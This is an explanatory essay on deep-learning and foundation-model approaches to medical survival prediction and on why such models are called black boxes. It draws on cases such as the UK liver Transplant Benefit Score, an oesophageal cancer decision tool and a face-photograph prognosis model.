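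Cox-Time, which Håvard Kvamme and colleagues published in 2019, drops the proportional hazards assumption without cutting time into intervals. It makes time an input to the network, so g(x) becomes g(t, x). At each death, the loss uses patients' scores at that moment. The kidney transplants discussed earlier multiplied the hazard by 2.8 in the first weeks and by 0.3 after a year or more. To reproduce this, the network would raise g(t, x) by 1.03 soon after the operation and lower it by 1.20 later on. DeepSurv could only use one number for the whole period. But because each patient's score changes over time in Cox-Time, the user gets no single risk score, and a program must add up the resulting hazards to get a survival curve.

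Other networks output the parameters of a formula for the survival curve. Deep Survival Machines, which Chirag Nagpal and colleagues published in 2021, mixes several standard distributions. One option is the Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^k), where a sets the time scale and k determines whether the hazard rises or falls. Suppose k is 1 and the network gives a weight of 0.3 to a curve with a = 2 years and 0.7 to a curve with a = 20 years. Five-year survival is then 0.3 × exp(−2.5) + 0.7 × exp(−0.25) = 0.57. Training maximises the likelihood, using the probability density at the time of death for patients who died and the probability of surviving past the last contact for censored patients.

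The user gets a smooth curve that covers any time, and can also see the mixture weights. Training fits the components to the data, and they need not correspond to real groups of patients, so a weight of 30 per cent is not necessarily a 30 per cent chance of having an aggressive form of the disease. The network that assigns the weights is as hard to interpret as DeepSurv's.

### Images, slides and repeated measurements

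All of these losses need only the network's final output, so the earlier layers can take almost any kind of input. For a scan, the earlier layers usually detect patterns in small patches of the image and combine them into larger patterns. A digitised pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, so programs tend to cut it into tiles, convert each tile into a list of several hundred numbers, and combine the lists into one for the whole slide. The last layer turns this combined list into a risk score or a set of interval probabilities, as it would for a table of clinical features.

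The numbers in the list have the same role as tumour size and grade in a Cox model, but they have no clinical names. Pathologists define tumour grade before anyone fits a model, and they can check each other's grading. Training sets the numbers for a slide by adjusting weights to reduce the loss, which depends only on how well the final prediction fits the outcomes. Nothing in this process pushes any one number to match a property that a pathologist would recognise. One number may respond to a mixture of cell density, staining and scanner type, and a single visible property may be spread over many numbers. The user can look at the slide and the prediction, but nobody could state the inputs to the last layer as facts about the patient.

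A model that uses repeated measurements has to summarise each patient's history. Kim and colleagues predict survival from the latest value of each measurement, its average so far, the current time and the future time of interest. This loses information. A patient whose creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) went from 90 to 110 to 160 has the same latest value and average as one whose creatinine went from 110 to 90 to 160, though only the first has been getting steadily worse. Dynamic-DeepHit, a 2019 extension of DeepHit, instead updates a list of internal numbers at each visit. It can in principle respond to the order of the measurements, but these numbers have no clinical names either.

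Kim and colleagues tested eleven methods on six datasets, and Dynamic-DeepHit had an average rank of 8.2. A joint model had the best average rank, 4.7. Joint models are an older statistical method that describes how each measurement changes over time and links that description to a Cox model. Random survival forests refitted at successive times had an average rank of 4.8. With so few datasets, most of the differences were within the margin of error.

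### Foundation models for tables

The networks described so far learn from a single dataset, which in medicine often contains only a few hundred patients. A tabular foundation model learns in advance, from a large collection of tables, many of them artificial, how outcomes tend to depend on features. To make a prediction, it takes as input a whole table of past patients and the new patient's features. Its weights do not change, so the hospital does not train anything.

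General-purpose models of this kind can predict yes-or-no outcomes but do not handle censoring. Kim and colleagues therefore split survival into a series of yes-or-no outcomes: whether a patient has died by year 1, by year 2 and so on. For censored patients, the outcomes after the last contact are missing, and leaving them out biases the result. For example, of the six patients in the first survival table, A, C and D have died by year 4, E and F are alive, and B's status is unknown. Two of the five patients with known outcomes are alive, which gives an estimated survival of 0.40. This estimate is too low because a patient who dies early has a known outcome for every later year, while a patient who lives may drop out.

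Kim and colleagues correct for this by giving early deaths less weight. Let G(t) be the probability that a patient is still uncensored at time t. B drops out in year 2, when five patients are under observation, so G falls from 1 to 0.8. No one else drops out before year 5. The weight of a death at time t is G(t) divided by G at the time of death.

| Patient | Status at year 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
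| A | died in year 1 | 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 |
| B | unknown | 0 |
| C | died in year 3 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |
| D | died in year 4 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |
| E | alive | 1 |
| F | alive | 1 |

The weighted share of deaths is 2.8/4.8, so survival is 0.42, the same as the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Kim and colleagues prove that with these weights, a good enough classifier will recover the true survival probabilities as the data grow, if censoring is independent. In their experiments, they gave the foundation models the table without weights, then used the weights to fit a simple correction to the predicted probabilities.

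Across 54 datasets with a median of 482 patients, the best version of the foundation model had an average concordance index of 0.699, compared with 0.695 for the Cox model, 0.665 for DeepSurv and 0.622 for DeepHit. Its integrated Brier score was 0.152, compared with 0.158 for the Cox model. Its advantage over the Cox model was small, but it clearly did better than the networks trained on each small dataset alone.

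Several groups have trained foundation models specifically for survival. *SurvPFN* (2026) learns from artificial datasets, using a loss that allows for censoring, and *Survival In-Context* (2026) uses DeepHit's loss with ten time intervals. *SurvICL* (Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) trains on simulated patients, whose true event times are all available, even for those who are censored. The model receives a censored table, but the loss compares its predictions with the true times, so it learns to allow for censoring without a special loss.

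SurvICL predicts 999 quantiles, which are the times by which 0.1 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on of similar patients would have had the event. If the 20 per cent quantile is three years, then S(3) is 0.80. The penalty for a wrong prediction depends on the quantile and on whether the predicted time is too early or too late. For the 10 per cent quantile, predicting a time three years too early gives a penalty of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and predicting one three years too late gives a penalty of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted time is earlier than 90 per cent of the events.

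The simulator assumes that a feature multiplies the odds of having had the event, not the hazard. A patient with a reference survival of 0.80 has odds of death of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Tripling the odds to 0.75 gives a survival of 0.57, whereas tripling the hazard gives 0.51. Under this assumption, the hazard ratio starts at 3 and shrinks towards 1, following the same formula as the earlier gamma example with θ = 1. When Alberge and colleagues switched to a simulator based on the Cox model and kept the network the same, the predictions got worse. A SurvICL user would have to study the simulator to find the odds assumption, whereas a Cox model's main assumption is visible in its formula.

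On 63 datasets not used in its design, SurvICL had the lower integrated Brier score in 82.9 per cent of comparisons with other methods. The Cox model came second with 71.3 per cent. SurvICL's lead over Cox was not statistically significant on datasets with fewer than 1,000 patients, and a boosted tree method did best on larger ones. The earlier foundation models all ranked below Cox, including Kim and colleagues' method, which had come out slightly ahead in their own tests. The choice of datasets may explain part of this disagreement, because Kim and colleagues left out datasets with more features than patients, while Alberge and colleagues included some from cancer genomics.

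A foundation model is opaque in a further way, because there is no model of the hospital's own patients to inspect. It computes each prediction from the whole table of past patients at once, using fixed weights learned largely or entirely from artificial data. Adding last month's patients to the table can therefore change a prediction without any retraining. A conditional inference forest also bases its predictions on past patients, but it gives each of them an explicit weight that a user could look up, whereas a foundation model mixes information from different patients in every layer.

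### Sampling event times

A generative model produces possible event times for a patient instead of calculating a curve directly. Pathak, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *EnSurv*, use this approach to predict how long transplanted kidneys last. Their model adds random noise to the patient's features, passes the result through a network and adds an ordinary weighted sum of the features:

log T = g(x + noise) + b·x

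Each new draw of noise gives another possible time of graft failure. If 3,900 of 5,000 draws give times longer than five years, the predicted probability that the graft survives five years is 0.78.

The loss is the average distance between the sampled log times and the actual one, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. Without the subtraction, the samples would bunch together around a single best guess. If the actual log time is 1, samples of 0 and 2 are each 1 away from it and 2 apart, so their loss is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Two samples of 2 are also 1 away from it but have no distance between them, so their loss is 1.

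For a censored patient, the model fills in the unknown future from the Kaplan-Meier curve of the whole cohort. In the six-patient example, B left in year 2, when S(t) was 0.83. The curve then drops by 0.21 in each of years 3 and 4. The model would therefore treat B as having a 25 per cent chance of failure in year 3, the same chance in year 4 and a 50 per cent chance of lasting to the end of the prediction period. It would assign these probabilities to anyone censored in year 2, however ill they were. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that this can overstate survival for high-risk patients and understate it for low-risk ones. Their model also leaves out the competing risk of dying with a working graft.

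EnSurv was trained on 243,443 US kidney transplants from 1987 to 2016, about 60 per cent of which were censored. Using information available after the operation, it had a concordance index of 0.663, compared with 0.646 for the Cox model and 0.649 for a network that mixes several Cox models. Its integrated Brier score, adjusted for censoring, was 0.160, compared with 0.162 for the Cox model. DeepSurv's concordance index was only 0.49, no better than chance, although another network built on the same Cox formula scored 0.646. This suggests that DeepSurv's training went wrong, so EnSurv's large lead over it is weak evidence that EnSurv is the better model.

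Pathak and colleagues present EnSurv as more open to clinical interpretation than other networks, because users can read the coefficients b. Dialysis in the first week, high creatinine at discharge and a high donor risk index were among the strongest signs of early graft failure. But the researchers had added a penalty during training that pushed the model to treat these three factors as harmful, so the direction of their effects is partly an assumption, though a medically sensible one.

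The coefficients also leave out g, which has two layers of 512 units and more than a quarter of a million weights. To include it, Pathak and colleagues rank features by the size of the weights along every path from input to output. They ignore plus and minus signs, so a feature can rank highly even if its paths largely cancel out. The ranking is the same for every patient, so it cannot explain why 3,900 of a particular patient's 5,000 draws were longer than five years.

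## Why are these models called black boxes?

People call random survival forests and deep survival networks black boxes because they cannot follow how these models get from the features to a prediction, which can happen for different reasons. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, users' lack of technical training, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at the scale people use them. She wrote about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, but the distinction also applies to medicine.

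Secrecy has little to do with the type of model. A company can sell a ten-coefficient Cox model as a web service that returns only "high risk" or "low risk", and a hospital using it knows no more about the model than it would about a neural network. Publishing the coefficients would end the secrecy. A forest is harder to publish because its leaves hold the death times of small groups of real patients.

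The Cox model can also be opaque to readers without training. Someone who does not know what a hazard is cannot interpret a hazard ratio, and nearly half the researchers in the 2019 study mentioned earlier misread it. Teaching can help, but a trained reader with the complete model file still faces Burrell's remaining source of opacity, which is what people usually mean when they call a forest or a network a black box.

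### Tracing one prediction through a forest

A Cox model with ten features may have ten coefficients. A forest of 1,000 trees with 50 leaves each holds 50,000 survival estimates, one per leaf. It also holds 49,000 yes-or-no questions, because each tree needs 49 splits to produce 50 leaves.

In a model made of 1,000 balanced trees with 50 leaves each, a single prediction uses only a fraction of the questions, because it takes about six to reach a leaf. Anyone with the model file could therefore reproduce the prediction by answering about 6,000 questions, looking up 1,000 leaves and taking the average. At ten seconds a question this would take about 17 hours, but a computer could print the whole trace in moments. Each question is clear, so an auditor could check every step.

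But a clinician could not learn from the trace why this patient's three-year survival is 0.76 and not 0.90. Age might appear in it hundreds of times, at different cut points, sometimes leading to a leaf with better survival and sometimes to one with worse, depending on the questions before it. Counting those appearances shows how often the trees used age, but not whether age raised or lowered this patient's risk. Someone has to summarise the trace, and any summary short enough to read leaves part of it out, whereas the Cox model's list is short and complete, at least for the hazard.

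A shorter calculation can still be hard to interpret. The network of about 2,700 weights that Katzman and colleagues used for heart attacks needs fewer steps per prediction than the forest, but its intermediate results are values such as an output of 0.4 from unit 17, which do not correspond to anything a clinician could check against the patient.

The label therefore fits some models better than others within the same family. A single survival tree with five leaves is easy to read, while a Cox model fitted to thousands of gene measurements has more coefficients than anyone could keep in mind.

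### Effects that vary with other features and with time

A plain Cox model gives each feature a single effect, but in a forest or a network a feature's effect may depend on the patient's other features. In the one-unit network described earlier, positive lymph nodes tripled the hazard of a patient over 70 but did not change that of a younger patient. Ten yes-or-no features form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and a flexible model can give any of these its own effect. A plain Cox model sets all 1,013 of these effects to zero on the log-hazard scale, so it has only ten coefficients to list.

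A feature's effect can also change over time. In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that protected them at first and harmed them later, as an effective but highly invasive therapy might. They fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest, then plotted each test patient's predicted survival with and without the treatment. Only the forest reproduced the change from benefit to harm. The Cox model had a single hazard ratio for the treatment, which was easy to read but wrong. Describing the treatment's effect in the forest requires a curve, and if the effect also depended on other features, each kind of patient would need a different one.

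### The survival scale adds interactions

The Cox model has looked simple so far because the comparison used hazards. Patients and clinicians usually want survival probabilities, and even in a Cox model, a feature does not have a single effect on those probabilities. The invented cancer model from the first section illustrates this.

| Patient | Log hazard (reference = 0) | Hazard (reference = 1) | Five-year survival |
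|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Over 70 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Positive nodes | 0.69 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Both | 1.10 | 3 | 0.51 |

The effects of age and positive nodes add up exactly on the log-hazard scale but not on the hazard scale, where age alone adds 0.5 and nodes alone add 1, but together they add 2. Age alone lowers survival by 8 percentage points and nodes alone lower it by 16, but together they lower it by 29 rather than 24. Age accounts for 8 of the 29 points if it is counted first and 13 if it is counted after nodes, and the model provides no basis for choosing between the two.

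The discrepancy also changes over time. Suppose the reference patient's survival has fallen to 0.30 after twenty years. Age alone then lowers it by 14 percentage points and nodes alone by 21, but together they lower it by only 27, because there is little survival left to lose. The two risk factors seem to reinforce each other at five years but overlap at twenty, although neither hazard ratio has changed.

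Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that the interactions found in a model can depend on the scale of its output. They split a model's prediction into a constant, a part for each feature and a part for each combination of features. For a Cox model with independent features and no interaction terms, the parts for combinations are zero on the log-hazard scale but not on the hazard or survival scale. They also show that if one effect in a model varies with time, converting to hazard or survival can make constant effects seem to vary too. Their theory covers models in which features multiply a baseline hazard. They also found different interactions in a DeepHit network, which makes no such assumption, when they switched from survival to the probability of death in a given interval.

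This makes it harder to tell what a black-box model has learned. Langbein and colleagues examined a boosted model of 100 trees that predicts survival with uveal melanoma, an eye cancer, from nine features. A small tumour and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but together they raised it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers suggest that the two features are partly redundant in the model. The Cox example shows the same pattern when the table is read from the bottom up. For the patient with both risk factors, removing age adds 13 points and removing the nodes adds 20, but removing both adds only 29. Some of the melanoma interaction may therefore come from the survival scale rather than from anything the trees learned about tumours.

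Explaining predictions in log hazards would avoid the problem and is mathematically easiest, because a Cox model's effects add up on that scale. But few patients would find "your age adds 0.41 to your log hazard" helpful, because it is far from answering the question they ask.

### Inputs without names

These difficulties arise even when every feature has a name. Langbein and colleagues also examined a DeepHit model for 990 breast cancer patients that combined eight clinical features with microscope slides. Each slide consisted of 523 patches on average, and another network had converted each patch into 1,536 numbers, for a total of about 800,000 numbers per slide.

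For one patient, the researchers could report that clear lymph nodes and breast-conserving surgery together pointed to a good outlook, a statement that a clinician can understand and question. For the slide, they could show which patches most affected the prediction, among the six that the network weighted most heavily. A pathologist could look at those patches but would not learn what the network had responded to in them, because the numbers representing them have no clinical names.

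### Who cannot see what

Opacity depends on the user as well as the model. A developer has the model file, the data and the training to understand them, and can test the model on any number of invented patients, but still has no explanation of a large random forest that is both short and complete. A clinician usually sees a few input boxes and a result, and may have neither the file nor the time to experiment, while a patient may not know that the model exists.

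A regulator with legal powers can demand the model file and hire people to test it. Their tests may show how accurate the model is for patients like those in the test data. Establishing how it would behave with unusual patients is much harder, because nobody can test every combination of features.

### A regression score that patients could not follow

A model can be opaque to the people it affects even without thousands of trees, as the UK's Transplant Benefit Score shows. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the score in March 2018 for offering livers from brain-dead donors to adults on a national waiting list. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the score as the difference between how long a patient could expect to live with a particular liver and without a transplant. One of the scheme's aims was to make liver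 offers more transparent, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old whose experience the *Financial Times* investigated in 2023. She found out about the algorithm's score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Seven patient organisations made a similar complaint in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), calling the calculation "a complex and somewhat abstract concept" and objecting that the weight of each variable was unclear.

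Yet the score comes from regression models with coefficients and baseline survival curves. Much of the difficulty comes from how the score is calculated from them. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, so a patient has a different score for every liver, and whether that score is high enough depends on who else is waiting. The calculation also subtracts one survival estimate from another. Each coefficient gives a feature's effect on the hazard, but the feature's effect on years of benefit depends on the patient's other features, for the reason shown in the cancer example. Publishing the coefficients would therefore only partly answer the charities' complaint, because no feature changes the benefit by a fixed number of years.

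Another problem is that the score counts only the first five years. Narayanan and colleagues report that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of those years after a transplant. Imagine a young patient who would live 3.5 of the five years without a transplant, and an older one who would live 2. Their benefits are 1 year and 2.5 years, and the decades that the young patient might gain after year five are not counted. Since the figure with a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without one. A reader could study the list of 28 features without discovering this, because it follows from the choice of outcome.

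The most striking flaw, as Narayanan and colleagues explain, was that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. In the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, criticised the score's output and its lack of transparency. The scheme had separate models for patients with and without cancer, so there was no coefficient for cancer that might have looked suspicious. To find the anomaly, someone had to run the same patients through both models.

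Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied to the criticism in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarises two points from the reply: that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the new score reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first point may justify a lower priority for some of these patients, but it does not make the model's behaviour easier to discover. The second has some support. The paper that described the scheme's aims found that waiting-list deaths fell in its first two years without harming survival after transplants. The longer-term evidence is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill within a year of joining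 the list was 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme.

Narayanan and colleagues nevertheless call the inscrutability of algorithms a myth. They argue that a patient cares mainly about how the system treats one case. Meredith, for example, found a web calculator built by a surgeon and his team, and could see how the score behaved without understanding its internals. Their argument is a good reason not to tell patients that they would not understand, and it applies equally to a random forest or a neural network, which can also be given a web calculator. But while a calculator can show patients that being older would raise their score, they can't see that the five-year limit is the reason unless someone discloses it.

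The score is much easier for its maintainers to read than a forest. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated its coefficients and baseline curves in October 2022. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, it set the coefficient for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant. A forest has no single number that could be changed to do this, so its developers would have to remove the feature and grow the trees again, which could change how the forest used every other feature.

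An official review of the scheme has since recommended larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft, lists a simpler design, a tool for calculating scores, an appeals process and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. NHS Blood and Transplant's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the system in use but does not give the formula.

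## What is lost in the clinic when no reason can be given?

In a hospital, a team of specialists usually agrees on a treatment plan, a doctor discusses it with the patient and writes it in the notes, and other doctors may review it later, especially if the patient comes to harm. At any of these points, someone may ask why the patient has a poor outlook or why that outlook calls for one treatment over another.

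A doctor can give a patient a reason to believe an opaque model's prediction if tests show that the model is well calibrated. The doctor can then say that about half of the patients with a prediction of 51 per cent were alive after five years. This does not show which facts about the patient led to the number, and people disagree about how much a clinic loses without that information.

### A tool for oesophageal cancer teams

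In the UK, a multidisciplinary team of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists discusses patients with cancer and recommends treatment. *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool* (Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts such a team's decisions. It cites a 2017 Cancer Research UK review, which found that teams had an average of two to three minutes per case.

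The researchers trained the tool on 953 patients from Southampton and tested it on 978 from Oxford. It uses facts that teams routinely discuss, such as age, tumour stage, other illnesses and performance status (a score for how active the patient is). One model predicts whether the team will choose surgery alone, chemotherapy before surgery, chemoradiotherapy before surgery, or palliative care, which does not aim to cure. For palliative patients, another model predicts one of five options: chemotherapy, radiotherapy, a stent to hold the gullet open, a stent combined with chemotherapy or radiotherapy, or best supportive care. A random survival forest of 1,000 trees then predicts how long the patient will live with that treatment.

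Thavanesan and colleagues rejected deep learning because they considered it too opaque for such high-stakes decisions. They also had too few patients to train a deep network well, and they note that tree-based models tend to do better on tables of clinical data. Yet a clinician cannot read the reason for a prognosis from 1,000 trees either. The researchers justify their choice of algorithms by saying that each is either interpretable in itself or suitable for post-hoc explanation.

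The forest ranked patients moderately well, with a concordance error (one minus the concordance index) of 0.33 in Southampton and 0.35 in Oxford. Its predictions were well calibrated for about 12 months after diagnosis. Beyond that, the researchers recommend relying on clinical judgement, because half of the palliative patients had died by six months and few lived long enough to test later predictions. However, the forest underestimated survival for patients with a predicted one-year survival of 60 to 80 per cent, and overestimated it for those above 80 per cent.

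While building the tool, the researchers interviewed clinicians and held workshops with 17 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and patient representatives. One clinician wanted to know how AI makes its decisions "before I can trust it". Others worried about bias, about losing their skills and their power to decide, and about who would be responsible for a mistake. Their understanding of machine learning varied widely. One participant said some colleagues thought of AI as a "magical tool" while others did not trust it at all.

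In response, the researchers added performance figures, a description of the training patients and a short guide to both. They also added LIME, a post-hoc method that makes small changes to a patient's features and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the prediction. A chart shows which features moved the prediction towards or away from a treatment.

LIME explains only the models that predict treatments. For the survival forest, the clinician sees a survival curve for the recommended treatment and can add one for an alternative. In the paper's example, the tool recommends palliative chemotherapy and the user compares it with radiotherapy. The display does not explain why either curve has its shape, and the gap between them may not be the effect of changing treatment.

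Even the LIME chart gives only a limited kind of reason. Thavanesan and colleagues chose to train the treatment models on what teams had done, because specialists have not agreed on a single measure of the best outcome. The chart can therefore show that a patient's age made chemotherapy less likely, but not whether past teams were right to offer older patients less of it.

The interviews are good evidence that clinicians ask for reasons, but they do not show that patients fare worse when clinicians have none. Other papers assert that opacity causes problems without measuring them. For example, Siddiqui, Al-Musa and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* that the black-box nature of machine learning makes it difficult for physicians to understand and trust, but their study compares models and does not test physicians.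 Measuring how opacity affects decisions requires experiments with clinicians.

### What a survival curve leaves out

Suppose the forest gives a patient a 35 per cent chance of surviving a year with chemotherapy, while the oncologist expected about 60. The patient once had a minor stroke and recovered fully, but the tool records such illnesses only as present or absent. If the team could see that the stroke had lowered the prediction, the oncologist could argue for discounting it. Without an explanation, the team knows that the stroke was an input but not whether it affected the prediction, so it has to choose between the two estimates based on how reliable the model and the oncologist have been in general. This loss is plausible, though with two or three minutes per case the team might not have time to study an explanation anyway.

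In shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and their likely results, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together. A calibrated survival curve helps with the likely results. For many patients this may be the most important part, since someone who will probably live for six months may not want to spend three of them travelling to a hospital.

But patients also ask why their outlook is poor and whether they can do anything about it. In the Cox example from the first section, the clinician could give the percentages and then point to the lymph nodes and the patient's age, whereas a clinician with only a curve has to stop at the percentages or guess at the reasons. Even a readable model would not fully answer these questions. An association between weight loss and shorter survival does not mean that regaining the weight would lengthen survival.

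The only documented case here is Sarah Meredith's attempt to get an explanation of the UK liver score, described in the previous section. That score came from regression models, so her case shows that such a conversation can fail however readable the model is.

The oesophageal tool also has a timing problem. Thavanesan and colleagues write that the choice of best supportive care depends above all on the patient's wishes, which doctors typically learn only in clinic, after the team has met. The tool has no input for those wishes, so its recommendation is ready before anyone has asked the patient, and explaining the recommendation would not change that.

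Doctors who were not present when a decision was made rely on the written record. A doctor who reads "not fit for surgery because of lung disease" knows what to check if the patient's breathing improves, but one who reads only "predicted one-year survival 35 per cent" does not. If the hospital has saved the inputs and the exact version of the model, the doctor can enter the new lung results and see whether the prediction changes, but someone has to think of doing so. This loss, too, has been argued rather than measured. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI.

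A second opinion is useful because another doctor can examine the same facts and point to the step they disagree with. Running the same model again only repeats the number. A different opaque model may produce a different number, but nobody can tell why the two differ. For instance, Thavanesan and colleagues trained one version of their models on Southampton patients and another on Oxford patients. Southampton used chemoradiotherapy before surgery relatively often, while Oxford preferred chemotherapy except for squamous cell cancers. If the two versions gave different recommendations for one patient, the difference might reflect the hospitals' habits rather than anything about the tumour.

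Even with an explanation of the prediction, a reviewer investigating harm to a patient cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the prediction was sound. If a patient with a predicted one-year survival of 80 per cent dies in the second month, the prediction may still have been sound, because one in five such patients should die within the year. The reviewer can check whether someone entered a wrong value. The oesophageal tool makes this mistake easy because it fills in default values and produces a prediction even if the user never changes them. Saved inputs would expose such an error whether or not the model is opaque.

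It is much harder to find out whether the model itself uses a feature in a way no doctor would accept. The liver score is again the documented example. Reading its coefficients did not reveal its implausible predictions for patients with cancer, and such a flaw would be at least as hard to find in a forest.

When clinicians asked who would be responsible for a mistake, Thavanesan and colleagues added a notice that the decision remains with the human user. A doctor can then be blamed for relying on a prognosis even though they had no way to check how the model reached it.

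### A prognosis from a photograph

The inputs in all these examples are at least clinical facts. In *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025) predict cancer survival from only a photograph of the patient's face. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in October 2026.

The researchers first trained a network on more than 40 million photographs of faces by hiding patches of each image and having the network fill them in. They then trained it further on photographs of 34,389 radiotherapy patients, using a loss that rewards the correct ranking of survival times. The network outputs a risk score between 0 and 1, which is not a probability of dying.

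In 3,822 other patients from the same American hospitals, the concordance index was 0.72, though it ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 across subgroups. More than half of the patients with scores above 0.9 died within 90 days, compared with 2 per cent of those with scores below 0.1. Each increase of 0.1 in the score went with a 17 per cent higher hazard after adjustment for age, sex, cancer site, the aim of treatment and other factors. In a second test on 4,892 Dutch patients, the hazard was 9 per cent higher for each 0.1 increase, even though that analysis adjusted for fewer factors.

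These results suggest that the photographs contain information about survival, but that information is hard to turn into a reason. The researchers mapped the parts of the image that most influenced the score and found them below the eyes and around the bridge of the nose. They link these areas to the facial changes that doctors have long associated with dying. The map shows where the network responded, but not whether it responded to hollow cheeks, skin colour, swelling or something no doctor would notice.

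Knowing the reason for a score could change the treatment. Suppose two patients both score 0.95, one dehydrated after days of vomiting and the other with cancer throughout the liver. The first needs fluids and might then tolerate chemotherapy well. Haugg and colleagues suggest that their models could flag patients unlikely to tolerate aggressive therapy. But the network learned from deaths, and a patient can die early because of frailty, which is a reason to limit treatment, or because of an aggressive cancer, which can be a reason to intensify it. Scores were higher for metastatic cancer (a median of 0.43) than for cancer that had not spread (0.24).

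The developers intend physicians to keep making the decisions. In Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026), the radiation oncologist Raymond Mak says the goal is to support physicians' judgement with a better estimate of physical reserve before intensive treatment. Some evidence suggests that photographs could help with this. Mass General Brigham reported that an earlier model, FaceAge, predicted short-term survival better than clinicians did for patients receiving palliative radiotherapy.

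Nobody has yet made that comparison for the new survival score. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*, Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, notes that the study did not measure doctors' own assessments of patients' general health and fitness. The score might therefore capture what a doctor already sees on entering the room. Bober, who is also an executive of a company that develops clinical risk models, adds that no one has validated the scores as survival probabilities for individuals. *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, who would like to see researchers make the best possible prediction from what the clinician already knows, then add the photograph and measure the improvement.

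Critics and developers also disagree about how much lighting and facial expression matter. The 2025 manuscript reports no significant effect of either on a companion model that estimates age from the face. Bober says that smiling or a change of lighting altered the estimated age by about two years on average, and by much more in some cases. Both could be true if some estimates rose while others fell. But a clinician looking at a single patient's result could not tell whether the lighting had affected it.

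### Is tested reliability enough?

Philosophers disagree about what a doctor should do if an opaque model performs better than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch assume for the sake of argument that AI systems will become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors. A general practitioner who is unsure about a scan ought to defer to a specialist who reads scans better. By the same reasoning, they argue, a doctor ought to follow the superior system unless something overrides that duty, such as a patient's right to refuse AI.

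In patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient are meant to share information, deliberate together and reach a shared understanding. A doctor who cannot find out why a system produced its output has little to share beyond that output. Bjerring and Busch conclude that a doctor who follows a better-performing but opaque system violates these ideals, and they leave open whether medicine should restrict such systems or relax the ideals. Chan also argues that physicians who use black-box algorithms compromise proper care.

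The main question is how much information the patient needs. If patient and physician need only the options, their likely results and the patient's priorities to deliberate together, a well-calibrated black box can predict those results as well as a readable model can. Gerdes takes a similar position in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, arguing that rigorous validation can provide much of what patients and physicians need to decide for themselves. But the patient may also need to judge whether the prediction fits their own case, as with the stroke in the earlier example, and general validation results do little to help with that judgment.

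Other philosophers go further and hold that tested reliability is enough. They point out that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it stabilises mood. A doctor's own judgement can be just as hard to explain, since experienced clinicians often combine many impressions without being able to list them.

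Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because more of the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying. Some argue that if reasons can be this misleading, choosing a less accurate model because its reasons are readable will lead to more deaths.

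Some authors call choosing a readable model over a more accurate black box a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* begins its reply by pointing out that a model helps only if clinicians use it, and that they may prefer the readable one. As an invented example, suppose clinicians alone choose the right treatment for 75 patients in 100, a black box would be right for 90, and a readable model for 86. If clinicians follow the black box for 40 of the 100 patients and the readable model for 80, about 81 patients get the right treatment with the black box and 84 with the readable model. If clinicians used both models equally often, the black box would do better, so this reply depends on how clinicians actually behave.

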